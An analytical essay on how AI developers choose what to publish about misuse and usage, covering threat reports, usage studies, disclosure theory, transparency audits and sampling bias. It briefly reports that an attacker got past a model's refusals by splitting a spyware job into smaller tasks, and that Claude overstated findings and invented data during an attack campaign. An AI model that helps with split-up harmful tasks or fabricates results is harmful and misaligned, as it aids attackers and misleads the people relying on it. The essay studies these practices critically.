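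OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, raises a bigger problem. It covers a Russian group that ran a front organisation in Latin America and an Iranian one that wrote under invented journalists' names. OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category Five, the first it had rated at that level. In May 2024 it had rated none of its five cases above Category Two, so a reader could easily conclude that AI had made propaganda much more powerful.

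The details don't support that conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material. They did sometimes use it for fakes, and Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) mentions forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. The operators also claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a false instruction about a Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, but OpenAI warns that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

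A rating of Five therefore covers everything the group did, including work by local researchers who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. It doesn't measure how much ChatGPT contributed. OpenAI itself considers the two operations similar to operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

The Iranian case shows how much a rating depends on which activity is rated. OpenAI gave the operators a Four for nearly 100 articles they placed with real publications, and a Two for the social media comments they produced in batches. The comments sound like the most automated part of the operation, but they drew few readers.

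### What gets a case into a report

Anthropic sorts its September cases into seven areas of harm: hacking, fraud, surveillance, covert influence, conventional weapons, dangerous biology, and distillation (illicitly using Claude's answers to train another model). It gives hacking about 37 pages and fraud about 4. An espionage campaign against two dozen government bodies takes longer to explain than a fake dating app, and defenders can learn more from it, so the page counts don't show that people use Claude for hacking nine times as often as for fraud.

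A case study can also cover a single brief use. One of the five biology cases concerns a grant application that someone wrote with Claude in about an hour. The writer was one customer of a reseller whose dozen or more customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic chose the application because of its subject, a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The report does not describe what most of the other customers were doing.

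Selection also affects Anthropic's statistics on misuse. Anthropic explains that the 832 accounts in its study of cyber misuse were only the banned accounts for which it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques.

OpenAI is fairly open about choosing cases for reasons other than their effect. It writes that the Burke Institute's significance lay less in its audience than in the infrastructure behind it. The accounts in its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), had an even smaller audience. The report describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that complained about the electricity used by American data centres and about American trade policy. Fake accounts linked to the second group also spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI assessed the activity as Category One, and most of the posts drew little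 or no engagement. The headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* added that the operation "achieved basically nothing".

OpenAI needs data centres, and many Americans object to them for reasons unrelated to China. A report that links such objections to a foreign government serves the company's interests even if every fact in it is correct. OpenAI calls the debate legitimate and says the operators exploited existing concerns. It also had a good reason to publish, since a foreign campaign against a private company is newsworthy even if it fails. But outside readers cannot tell how many other failed operations OpenAI found that month, or whether any of them praised data centres.

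### Why developers tell cases without a total

The best argument for reporting chosen cases is that it suits the people who have to stop the next attack. A bank's security team needs to know what fraudsters have started to do and which websites and accounts belong to them. It gains little from learning that a tiny fraction of conversations involve fraud. Anthropic publishes lists of technical traces, such as websites and accounts, and hopes other developers will recognise similar behaviour on their own services.

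Other companies need this help because attackers rarely use only one product. OpenAI observed in February that attackers combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models at different stages. Anthropic found the Kenyan case because OpenAI had seen similar activity first.

Deterrence is a weaker reason. Exposure probably hurts a firm that sells fake followers to politicians, because its clients pay for discretion. Anthropic named the companies behind two such operations. People who work for a government or hide behind rented accounts have less to lose. Anthropic expects the person behind the Bangladeshi operation to open new accounts, and the biology platform had already opened new ones.

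Developers also leave out details to protect people and investigations. In the biology cases, Anthropic withholds the institutions, countries, techniques and most of the biological agents. It describes the users as working scientists, does not assert that they meant harm, and says that naming them could put them at risk. The precaution is reasonable, but it leaves readers least able to check some of the most frightening cases. The word "misuse" also covers people who may have been doing legitimate research from a country where Claude isn't available.

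None of these reasons rules out giving a total as well. A company could describe five cases in detail and also state how many investigations it closed that year, without telling an attacker anything useful.

### The dispute over checking the claims

Critics had complained about verification before September 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, that the attacks had succeeded in a few cases, and that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing they could test. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, pointed out that it had released no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that let others look for the same attacker in their own systems. Yann LeCun, then Meta's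 chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with dubious research to get freely downloadable models regulated out of existence.

Beaumont's objection is the stronger of the two. Security companies routinely publish such traces, and without them no other victim or investigator can confirm that an attack took place. LeCun's objection is about motive, but a company can have a commercial motive for reporting something that really happened. Anthropic also reported that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its work, a detail few advertisers would choose to include.

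Anthropic answered part of the criticism in September 2026, when it published indicators for many of its cases. It also said that the way of working it had described in November had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, but this too is Anthropic's own account. Outside researchers can now look up a suspicious web address, but they still cannot confirm that AI agents did nearly all of the work in a particular theft.

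Cases like these can also make the product look impressive. When Anthropic writes that one person using Claude achieved what used to take a team of skilled operators, a customer with a lawful project may read it as a recommendation. The company's statement that it found no malicious activity on its most capable models, apart from one case of illicit distillation, makes the safeguards on those models look effective. The report appeared on 10 September, and the company filed to go public on 26 October. A week after the report came out, Goswami (2026) argued in *OpenAI will tell us when the world is ending* that transparency helps a great deal with investors as well as the public.

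The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic had already published three such reports the year before. The report's contents are a better test, and they include things a company would rather not tell its future shareholders. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying tools, but Anthropic concedes that its safeguards worked less well when the user broke the job into smaller tasks. Opus 5, one of its newest models at the time, drafted the virus researcher's whole grant application without triggering a block. But Anthropic chose which failures to include, and nobody outside the company knows whether it left out worse ones.

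Developers also point to outside evidence, and some of it is good:

- The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that the Burke Institute listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.
- All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of people in the Central African case.
- Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, had described a surveillance company's product from a leaked brochure in 2023, and its features closely match what Anthropic saw a user building in 2026.
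- X appears to have suspended the accounts in one of OpenAI's two June cases before OpenAI reported them, for reasons of its own.

Microsoft's paper on hotel WiFi likewise describes a method that Anthropic's investigators saw in use. In all of these cases, the outsiders confirmed something outside the chat, such as a website, a radio station or an attack. They could not see what the user had asked the model to do, or how good the answers were. Their evidence is therefore much stronger support for the claim that an operation was real than for any estimate of uplift.

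### Customer stories

The claim that one person did the work of a team is just as common in benefit reports. In 2024 OpenAI published a customer story about Klarna, a Swedish payments company. Klarna's new assistant had handled two-thirds of the company's customer service chats in the assistant's first month, and Klarna said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna had its own reasons to look efficient, and the figure covered only one month.

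In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it would recruit people for customer service again. Klarna kept the assistant, so the project hadn't failed. But anyone who read only the original story would have missed what the company learned in the following year, and a customer whose assistant had failed badly from the start would not have been featured in a story.

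Threat reports have the advantage of including some failures, which customer stories tend to leave out. A developer can describe an attack without the attacker's approval, but it needs a customer's permission to use the company's name, and few companies agree to be named as an example of failure. Developers also have less reason to publish a customer's failure, since it doesn't help sell the product, while a failed attack such as the Yemeni rocket case is still alarming enough to report.

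### Time saved, as users remember it

In December 2025, OpenAI improved on stories about single companies with a survey of about 9,000 workers at nearly a hundred companies. Users of ChatGPT's business version said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day. Because thousands of people answered, one enthusiastic customer could not determine the result, and OpenAI could compare departments.

The measure was still the workers' own estimate. If the estimate is right, the 40 to 60 minutes saved is 8% to 12.5% of an eight-hour day. A company of 1,000 people who each saved 50 minutes a day would gain the equivalent of about 104 extra full-time staff. Its managers should be able to see that gain in the company's output or wage bill, but they might not if people spent the saved time checking the AI's work or writing longer reports.

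People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks, choosing at random which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but the measured times showed it had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is weak evidence about programming in late 2026, but workers who answer surveys still rely on the same kind of impression.

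The survey also had no control group of similar workers without ChatGPT, and its respondents worked for companies that had paid for the product. A company that tried ChatGPT, gained nothing and cancelled would have been left out. OpenAI could have reduced these problems by surveying former customers, or asking a company to give half of a department access three months before the other half.

### Researchers' sessions and patients' questions

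Anthropic's study of researchers, published in November 2026, drew on records of 207,049 sessions instead of memory. No one can hand-pick that many sessions because they turned out well, so routine and disappointing work is much more likely to appear than in an interview with a prize-winning laboratory.

A session is only a small part of a research project. Suppose a biologist spends forty sessions with Claude analysing data from an experiment and then discovers that the samples had been mixed up. The sessions may look productive even though the project has produced nothing. To measure the benefit to science, Anthropic would have to follow projects to their end, including the ones that researchers abandoned, and compare them with similar projects that didn't use Claude. Without that comparison, Anthropic couldn't tell whether a laboratory that published more after adopting Claude did so because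 of Claude or because it was already growing.

Benefit reports come closest to lobbying when they cover health. In January 2026, OpenAI published a report on how Americans use ChatGPT to deal with their health system. According to the report, more than 40 million people a day worldwide asked ChatGPT about health, and about seven in ten health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. The report also included stories of patients and doctors whom ChatGPT had helped. OpenAI used this material to argue for policies such as opening publicly funded medical data to AI and setting out a clearer route to approval for medical devices that use AI.

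The numbers are good evidence of demand. Someone who describes a child's fever to a chatbot at two in the morning probably can't reach a doctor, and a government planning its health services should want to know how often that happens. But the numbers don't show that the child got better care, because a parent who received dangerous advice is counted the same as one who received good advice. The patient stories don't show how often the advice helped either, since they were chosen because things had gone well. A regulator deciding how strictly to test medical AI needs to know how often it gives harmful answers, and OpenAI did not provide that figure alongside its proposals.

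OpenAI has also produced better evidence than chosen cases. In 2025 it worked with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, on a study of 39,849 patient visits. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes, and others worked without it. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. Having a comparison group also led to a less flattering result. When the researchers asked patients afterwards how they were, they found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

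## The critics' case that voluntary publication misleads

Klarna's customer service figures and OpenAI's health figures may all be correct. Critics of voluntary publication can accept that and still object to how a company decides which figures reach the public. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer chooses the question, the sample and the moment of publication.
2. The developer gains when the results look good.
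3. Outsiders can't check the results or see what the developer left out.
4. Therefore the published results, taken together, are biased in the developer's favour, even if every figure is right.

Suppose a developer runs ten honest studies of its model, of which six are flattering and four embarrassing. It publishes the six flattering studies and one of the embarrassing ones. Without anyone falsifying anything, 86% of the published studies favour the model, when the true share is 60%.

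The critics' premises fit some reports better than others. OpenAI updates Signals every month and Anthropic publishes its enforcement figures every half-year, so neither company has much freedom over when to publish them. Both have far more freedom with threat reports and customer stories.

The conclusion also goes slightly further than the premises allow, because a developer with the opportunity and motive to mislead could still publish a fair selection. It follows only that readers can't tell whether it has, and so shouldn't treat the published results as a fair sample of what the developer knows. This is a weaker charge than bias, but it is harder to answer, because another accurate report would not rebut it.

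### Why silence ought to fail

Economic theory offers a reason to worry less. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain assumptions, a seller gains nothing by withholding bad news, a result known as unravelling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains that the firm with the best news publishes it, so the audience concludes that any silent firm has something worse. The firm with the second-best news then publishes too, to avoid being confused with the rest, and so on.

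Imagine five developers whose models produce 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 harmful conversations per million. The public knows these five rates but not which developer has which. It also knows that every developer has measured its own rate. Publishing costs nothing, and a developer that lies will be caught.

If all five developers stay silent, the public assumes each has the average rate, 30. The developers at 10 and 20 look worse than they are, so they publish. The three still silent now have an average of 40, which gives the developer at 30 a reason to publish. That leaves two with an average of 45, so the developer at 40 publishes. Everyone can then work out that the last one has a rate of 50, even if it never publishes.

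Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this unravelling can stop partway if disclosure harms the discloser. Suppose publishing hurts each developer as much as adding 12 to its rate would. The developers at 10 and 20 still publish. For the developer at 30, publishing is now as bad as having a rate of 42, but if it stays silent, the public assumes its rate is 40. It therefore stays silent, as do the two developers with higher rates.

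In 1985 Ronald Dye dropped a different assumption, that the audience knows whether the sender has the information. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each rate, and only one of each pair has measured its rate. The five that haven't measured can't publish a figure, and of the five that have, only those at 10, 20 and 30 do. The public can't tell which of the seven silent developers have measured, so it can only judge them by their average rate, about 34. The developers at 40 and 50 therefore look better by staying silent.

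Unravelling can also fail when the sender doesn't know what the audience wants to hear, the case covered in the CLS Blue Sky Blog article. A high rate of automation, for instance, might please a developer's investors but alarm people whose work the model could do. A developer that can't predict who will react most strongly may find it safer to say nothing.

### Which assumptions hold for AI developers

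Measurement probably costs the largest developers little, since their models already label millions of conversations. The legal and commercial costs may be larger. Wan and colleagues, who compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, suggest that companies report less about risks than about capabilities partly because reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits. A plaintiff can use a published rate of harm in court, but not the public's suspicion that the rate is high.

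Developers also cite competition as a reason to withhold information. Anthropic answered 27 of the Index researchers' 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary. Google said that figures on computing power could help rivals reconstruct its approach. Competition is a reasonable defence of secrecy about how a company trains its models, but it is much less persuasive for a fraud rate, since a rival would learn almost nothing from it about building a better model.

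The assumption that the public knows what the developer has measured is the one that fails most clearly. OpenAI's published list of topics has no category for harmful use, but readers can't tell whether its safety staff keep a separate count. On many other subjects, readers wouldn't know to ask whether a count exists. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime, fuel included. A wary buyer can think of comparisons missing from the chart, such as repairs or noise. A reader of a usage study has a much harder task, because a developer can analyze its own records in almost any way.

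Unravelling also depends on an audience that notices silence and acts on it. Some evidence suggests that companies disclose more when their audience is demanding. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses disclosed more than those with large consumer services. IBM scored 95 out of 100, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Unlike someone asking a chatbot for a recipe, these companies' customers build products on the models and take on some of the risk, so they have reason to ask questions. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues place in the same group, scored only 39, and four companies are too few to prove the point.

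So the theory doesn't answer the critics' objection to voluntary publication, but it does show that a silent developer isn't necessarily hiding something. In Dye's version of the example, five of the seven silent developers had no figure to publish.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Theory can't show how much developers leave out, but two groups have tried to measure it. The Index, the more systematic attempt, covers foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Its latest edition came out in December 2025. Wan and colleagues set 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what goes into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its distribution and use.

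The Index's researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then respond, which raised scores by nearly ten points on average. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which houses the Index, has partnerships with Google and IBM, though the researchers state that these did not affect the scoring.

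Two of the Index's subject areas bear directly on how people use the models.

| Area | What a company must disclose | Average | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data (5 indicators) | Where it has usage data; the amount of use; what people use the model for; use by place; how it keeps and deletes data | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Impact (7 indicators) | Its own main products built on the model; other companies' products; number of users; consumer and business shares; largest business customers; largest government contracts; an assessment of benefits | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |

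The scores for Google and OpenAI are out of date. Companies wrote their reports in May and June 2025, before OpenAI published its first large usage study and more than a year before ATLAS. Both companies would probably score better on usage data today.

A high score doesn't always mean that a company has revealed much about use. Wan and colleagues also give a point when a company states that it lacks the information and names whoever has it. Writer scored 100% on usage data, although no company gave detailed statistics on the amount of use, and both Writer and IBM said that they lacked key information from the businesses that run their models. The rule is still sensible because it rewards a company for making clear whether it lacks information or is withholding it, which the public can't tell in Dye's version of the example.

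The Index has indicators for an assessment of benefits, misuse incidents and enforcement statistics, but none for how common harm is. A company could therefore score 100 without publishing a rate of fraud.

### How much of the fall is real

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by members of the team, gives the 2025 figure as 40.

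Most of the fall comes from scoring different companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index for the first time and averaged 21.5, while several companies from the previous edition dropped out. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by five or six points, roughly a third of the headline drop, to about 49.

New indicators may explain some or all of that remaining third. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are adapted from older ones and nine are unchanged. Many are also stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. How the researchers collect information also matters. Companies that write their own reports tend to score about twice as high as those that don't, and Anthropic and Mistral wrote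 theirs in 2024 but not in 2025.

Some of the decline is real, however. OpenAI named Microsoft as its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. It also disclosed less about misuse in the technical documents that accompany its models. For GPT-4, it explained how reviewers and automated systems detected violations, and how it warned, suspended or banned users. For o3, a later model, it said little more than that the model could refuse to make certain images.

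Of the nine companies, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The eight other than IBM fell by about ten points on average. The evidence therefore supports saying that several important companies became more secretive, but not that the whole industry became 17 points less transparent.

The Stanford HAI article mentions the new criteria and the new companies, but its headline leaves out both. The following year, the summary in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) was simply that transparency "declined in 2025 after improving the previous year". Auditors also choose a comparison and a headline, and here they chose the one that made their finding look larger. Unlike the developers, Wan and colleagues published enough of their scores for readers to see this and redo the calculation.

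### Partnership on AI's review

The second audit, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, covers only what happens after a company releases a model. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya wrote the report, which was published in April 2026. Partnership on AI's *Resource Library* listed no later edition at the start of November. Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed 13 organisations, including Microsoft, which declined to take part in the Index. They did not review xAI.

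Pratt and Tanjaya assessed 19 activities, grouped into four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing users' feedback. They rated progress in words instead of points, so their ratings are harder to check than the Index's scores. They rated progress on usage information outside the leading group as limited in one summary table and moderate in another. The ratings also measure improvement since 2025, and a company can make significant progress from a very low starting point.

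The critics' findings are more useful when they concern particular subjects. Developers report child sexual abuse material, but Partnership on AI found that the prevalence of every other kind of misuse remains unknown. Developers warn about risks to entry-level workers but have published no research on worker abuse or on where they get their labour. Some report security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society.

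Much of this is what the critics would expect. Figures on use and work help show that a product matters, whereas a rate of fraud or bad medical advice would embarrass its maker. Child abuse material may be the exception because American law requires online services to report any they find.

The warnings about entry-level jobs fit the critics' case less well, because a company interested only in flattering results might have kept quiet about them. Some uses are also easier to detect than others, which could explain much of the selective disclosure. A classifier can easily recognise a request for a cover letter, but a fraudster rarely mentions the fraud, and the victim never appears in the chat. Both audits examined what companies had published, not what they knew, so neither can show whether a company omitted a harm because it was hard to detect or because the company wanted to hide it.

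Pratt and Tanjaya add that developers increasingly share information privately under new laws and voluntary commitments. Some officials may therefore know more than the public. That weakens the premise that no outsider can check developers' claims, but it doesn't help a reader who has only the published reports.

### Facebook's missing quarter

To show that a company withheld a result because it was unflattering, someone has to find the result. Someone found such a result at Facebook in August 2021. Critics had complained that inflammatory and misleading posts dominated the site. As Bond (2021) reported in *Facebook Reveals Most Viewed Posts To Rebut Claims It’s Rife With Disinformation*, the company responded by publishing lists of the 20 posts, pages, links and web domains seen by the most American users.

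Facebook's "first quarterly report" on widely viewed content covered April to June. Pixel Envy's *Facebook Shelved an Earlier ‘Widely Viewed Content’ Report Because It Looked Bad* notes that the choice of months was one of many questions the report raised. Two days later, the New York Times reported that Facebook had prepared a similar report for January to March, but executives had held it back because they feared it would make the company look bad. The newspaper had a copy of the earlier report and the executives' emails.

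In the first quarter, the most-viewed link on Facebook in the United States was a news story suggesting that a COVID-19 vaccine might have been involved in a doctor's death. The Epoch Times's page Trending World had reached 81.4 million accounts. Facebook had barred The Epoch Times from advertising for repeatedly breaking its rules, according to *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*, Qatar Tribune's reprint of the New York Times story.

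Facebook released the missing report the next day. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had held it back "because there were key fixes to the system we wanted to make" (Michigan Public, 2021). Facebook may have wanted both to make fixes and to avoid embarrassment, but the emails are better evidence of what worried the executives than a statement made after the story broke.

The episode also fits Dye's theory closely. Facebook benefited from staying silent while the public didn't know that the first report existed. Once the New York Times revealed its existence, Facebook had nothing to gain from silence and published the report within a day.

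Facebook's case shows that a company can publish accurate figures for one quarter and withhold the previous quarter's because they look worse. The shelved report didn't prove that Facebook was full of misinformation, because a list of the most popular links doesn't show what share of all viewing they made up, and the vaccine story was a news article, not an invention. One decision at a social media company also doesn't show what AI developers do, though resignations at OpenAI have raised a similar question about that company.

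### The case for not punishing those who publish

Defenders can reply that developers already publish more than most companies do. Makers of word processors don't release monthly figures on what people write, and telephone companies don't publish case studies of the fraudsters who use their lines. Few companies in any industry would voluntarily disclose that a customer had used their product to write guidance software for rockets. The comparison with ordinary software is fair. Developers compare less well with makers of medicines and aircraft, who report when their products hurt someone, though they do so because the law requires it.

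The reports are also useful. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) welcome Anthropic's September threat report because it gives governments, security teams and other developers specific cases to work with, such as a system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. They find this more informative than general warnings about human extinction. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it, so neither is likely to defend secrecy. They also want companies' disclosures to be more consistent and easier to compare.

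The defenders' best argument is that unravelling works only if silence hurts a company more than disclosure does, and public criticism can easily reverse that. In the earlier example of ten developers, if the one with a rate of 20 publishes, newspapers report that its chatbot produces 20 harmful conversations in every million. Readers have no other figure to compare this with, so they come to judge the developer as if its rate were 45. If it had not published, they would have assumed a rate of 32.5, the average of the eight developers that would then have been silent, so it will not publish the next year.

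Developers can avoid some criticism by not disclosing. Critics accused Anthropic of hype over its threat reports, a complaint that can't be made about xAI, which doesn't seem to have issued any. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part in the Index and received no score, while OpenAI took part and had a 14-point fall published. Stanford CRFM, which runs the Index, reports that the share of contacted companies willing to submit reports fell from 74% to 30% in a year. Some of those that refused may have decided that a low score was worse than none, although the companies that explained their refusal gave other reasons, including that staff were too busy.

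Critics can accept this point without giving up their argument, since Facebook was also publishing more than it had to. They could direct more of their criticism at developers that publish nothing, and ask those that do publish whether they have measured what their reports leave out.

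## What the sampling rules leave out

The methods section of a usage study usually lists the users and conversations that the researchers left out. Developers say these exclusions fit the study to its question, but critics suspect they also remove the uses a company would least like to discuss. Readers seldom know why a company chose an exclusion, but they can often work out which way it skews the results.

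### Whom and what each study excludes

OpenAI's 2025 paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, has the longest list of exclusions. OpenAI describes it as a study of consumer use, so it leaves out business plans and the API. It also excludes users who gave their age as under 18, people who had told OpenAI not to train on their chats, conversations that users had deleted, and accounts that OpenAI had closed or banned.

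The paper excludes minors, so it probably understates how much people use ChatGPT for homework. Even among adults, use leans heavily towards the young. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages.

The effect of leaving out deleted conversations is harder to judge, but people have more reason to delete a chat about a rash, a debt or an affair than one about a recipe. People who opt out of training may also be worried about privacy, or may be lawyers and doctors working with client or patient records. Both exclusions therefore probably lower the share of sensitive conversations in the sample, and leaving out people who opt out may also lower the share of professional ones.

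Dropping banned accounts has the clearest effect. Banned users are presumably a small minority, so dropping them hardly changes the share of recipe requests, but it removes the people OpenAI judged to have broken its rules most seriously. Any fraud rate calculated from the remaining accounts would mostly measure fraud that OpenAI had missed.

Excluding business accounts works against OpenAI's interests. OpenAI likes to stress ChatGPT's economic value, and a rule designed to make the company look good would have included customers who pay to use ChatGPT for work.

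Anthropic's economic index covers business use better, because half of its January sample was API traffic, which Anthropic says comes mostly from businesses. But that half includes only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so it omits customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service, as many large firms do. According to *Anthropic Economic Index*, an unofficial viewer of the January data, the Claude.ai half came from the free and Pro plans, so it also omits companies that buy Claude for whole teams.

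Microsoft has studied consumers and businesses separately. *Working with AI* (2025), its study of Copilot conversations from 2024, covers only the free version in the United States. Half of its 200,000 conversations are a random sample. In the other half, the user clicked a thumbs up or thumbs down. Because such users may be unusual, the researchers used that half only to measure satisfaction.

*AI in the Enterprise* (2026) examines the version of Copilot built into Microsoft's office software. Its main sample is 105,000 random conversations from business users worldwide, and it excludes educational institutions and data restricted by European storage rules. To compare industries, the researchers chose five to eleven companies in each of three industries, all with significant and sustained use of Copilot. This is a sensible way to compare how bankers and manufacturers use the tool, but it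 can't show how many companies bought Copilot and then didn't use it.

Google's ATLAS is broader than most. Outside work, Google found use in activities that fill about 98% of Americans' waking time. That figure measures breadth, though, and a category such as socialising doesn't distinguish help with a birthday toast from help with harassing a former partner.

| Study | Left out | Likely effect on the published shares |
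|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 paper | Minors, business plans, API traffic, people who opted out of training, deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts | Less homework, work, misuse and sensitive conversation |
| OpenAI's Signals | Business accounts, Codex, any cell of 100 or fewer messages | Less work and coding; rare uses disappear |
| Anthropic's economic index | Team and enterprise plans, API traffic through other companies' clouds, small groups | Less work at large firms; rare uses disappear |
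| Google's ATLAS | Gemini features inside Google's office software | Less office work |
| *Working with AI* | Business versions, users outside the United States | Less office work |
| *AI in the Enterprise* | Consumers, educational institutions, restricted European data | More office work, less study |

### Why researchers leave things out

Some of these exclusions protect users and have little to do with the research question or the company's reputation. A company would betray users' trust if it kept their deleted chats for its economists to study, or if it studied the chats of people who had opted out of training. Companies leave out small groups to protect their members' privacy. These exclusions still make the reported usage look better, but it would be unfair to call them a way of hiding things.

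Independent researchers, who have no product to protect, also leave out awkward material. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) looks for conversations that went wrong without the user complaining. It uses WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with OpenAI's models. The researchers kept the 478,498 English conversations, removed immediate refusals and everything WildChat's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, and then drew 100,000 at random from the rest. The exclusion makes sense, because attempts to trick a model into writing pornography reveal little about whether it fails ordinary users in ways they don't complain about.

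There would be some reason to be more suspicious of the same filter in a company's study. Anyone who thinks the researchers removed something important can download WildChat and restore it, but only OpenAI can do that with the banned accounts.

Readers can judge a company's sampling rule more fairly by whether the company reports how much data it removed and roughly what that data contained. OpenAI could report how many messages came from banned accounts without disclosing any of them.

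### How a filter changes a percentage

How much a filter distorts the results depends less on how many conversations it removes than on which ones. If 100 of 1,000 conversations concern gambling, its true share is 10%. A filter then removes 480 conversations, or 48%, and leaves 520.

If gambling is equally common in the conversations the filter removes and the ones it keeps, the filter removes 48 of the 100 gambling conversations. The other 52 are 10% of the 520 conversations that remain, so gambling's share is unchanged even though the filter discarded nearly half the data.

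Now suppose that the filter removes 90 of the 100, because it keeps only conversations about work and few people gamble for a living. The other ten are in a remaining sample of 520, so the study reports 1.9%. The published figure is less than a fifth of the true one, even though every conversation in the study is labeled correctly.

| Gambling conversations removed | Left in the study | Published share |
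|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 100 of 520 | 19.2% |
| 48 of 100 | 52 of 520 | 10.0% |
| 80 of 100 | 20 of 520 | 3.8% |
| 90 of 100 | 10 of 520 | 1.9% |

In general, if a use has a true share *s*, and the filter removes a fraction *d* of all conversations and a fraction *c* of that use, the published share is

*s* × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

In the first row of the table, a work filter that keeps every coding conversation nearly doubles the share of coding. Readers who know only that a filter removed 48% can't tell whether a published figure is too high, too low or right. They also need to know *c*, which usually only the company can work out.

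### The AI Observatory

In August 2026 a group of academics tried to estimate, from outside the companies, what the sampling rules leave out. Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT doctoral graduate, led the project, called the AI Observatory, with colleagues from both universities, the Data Provenance Initiative and other institutions. Guo's MIT Technology Review article, *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, quotes Reuel's complaint about the companies' reports: "there is no independent source to corroborate it".

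MINT Research's *An independent AI-use audit finds what company reports miss* combines conversations from seven existing datasets, all of which it describes as collected with users' consent: WildChat, ShareGPT, AI Archive, LMSYS-Chat-1M, Chatbot Arena, a set of shared Grok chats and data from the National Internet Observatory. The combined set has 24,521 conversations from between 2023 and 2025, containing 85,633 turns (a turn is one prompt and its answer). The conversations are between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

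The team then labelled everything with 145 features, covering what the person wanted, how the model answered, the topic and any sensitive content. Using the same labels for every company's models makes the models easier to compare. People used Claude more for coding, ChatGPT more for homework help, Gemini more for social conversation and role play, and Grok more for news and politics. Grok also accounted for most of the misinformation.

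A reproduction of Anthropic's method for selecting conversations about work would have removed 48% of the conversations in the Observatory's collection. MINT Research reports higher rates in the removed conversations than in Anthropic's analysis for harassment and hate (27.5% against 5.66%), sexual content (16.7% against 2.4%), and health and relationships (44.2% against 31.2%).

### What the contrasts compare

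The phrase "Anthropic's analysis" is ambiguous. The lower figures might be results Anthropic published about Claude, or they might describe the 52% of the Observatory's own conversations that passed Anthropic's filter.

The second reading is much more likely. Anthropic's economic index has no question about harassment or hate, so the researchers could not have taken the 5.66% figure from it. They could easily have calculated it by applying their own labels to the conversations they kept. On this reading, both figures in each pair come from the same collection and use the same labels, and the only difference is whether the filter kept or removed the conversations.

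Harassment and hate would then appear in 0.48 × 27.5% + 0.52 × 5.66%, or about 16.1%, of all the conversations. The next table gives the same calculation for the other two.

| Content | Removed by the filter | Kept | Whole collection, calculated | Part of this content that the filter removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% | 16.1% | 82% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 87% |
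| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

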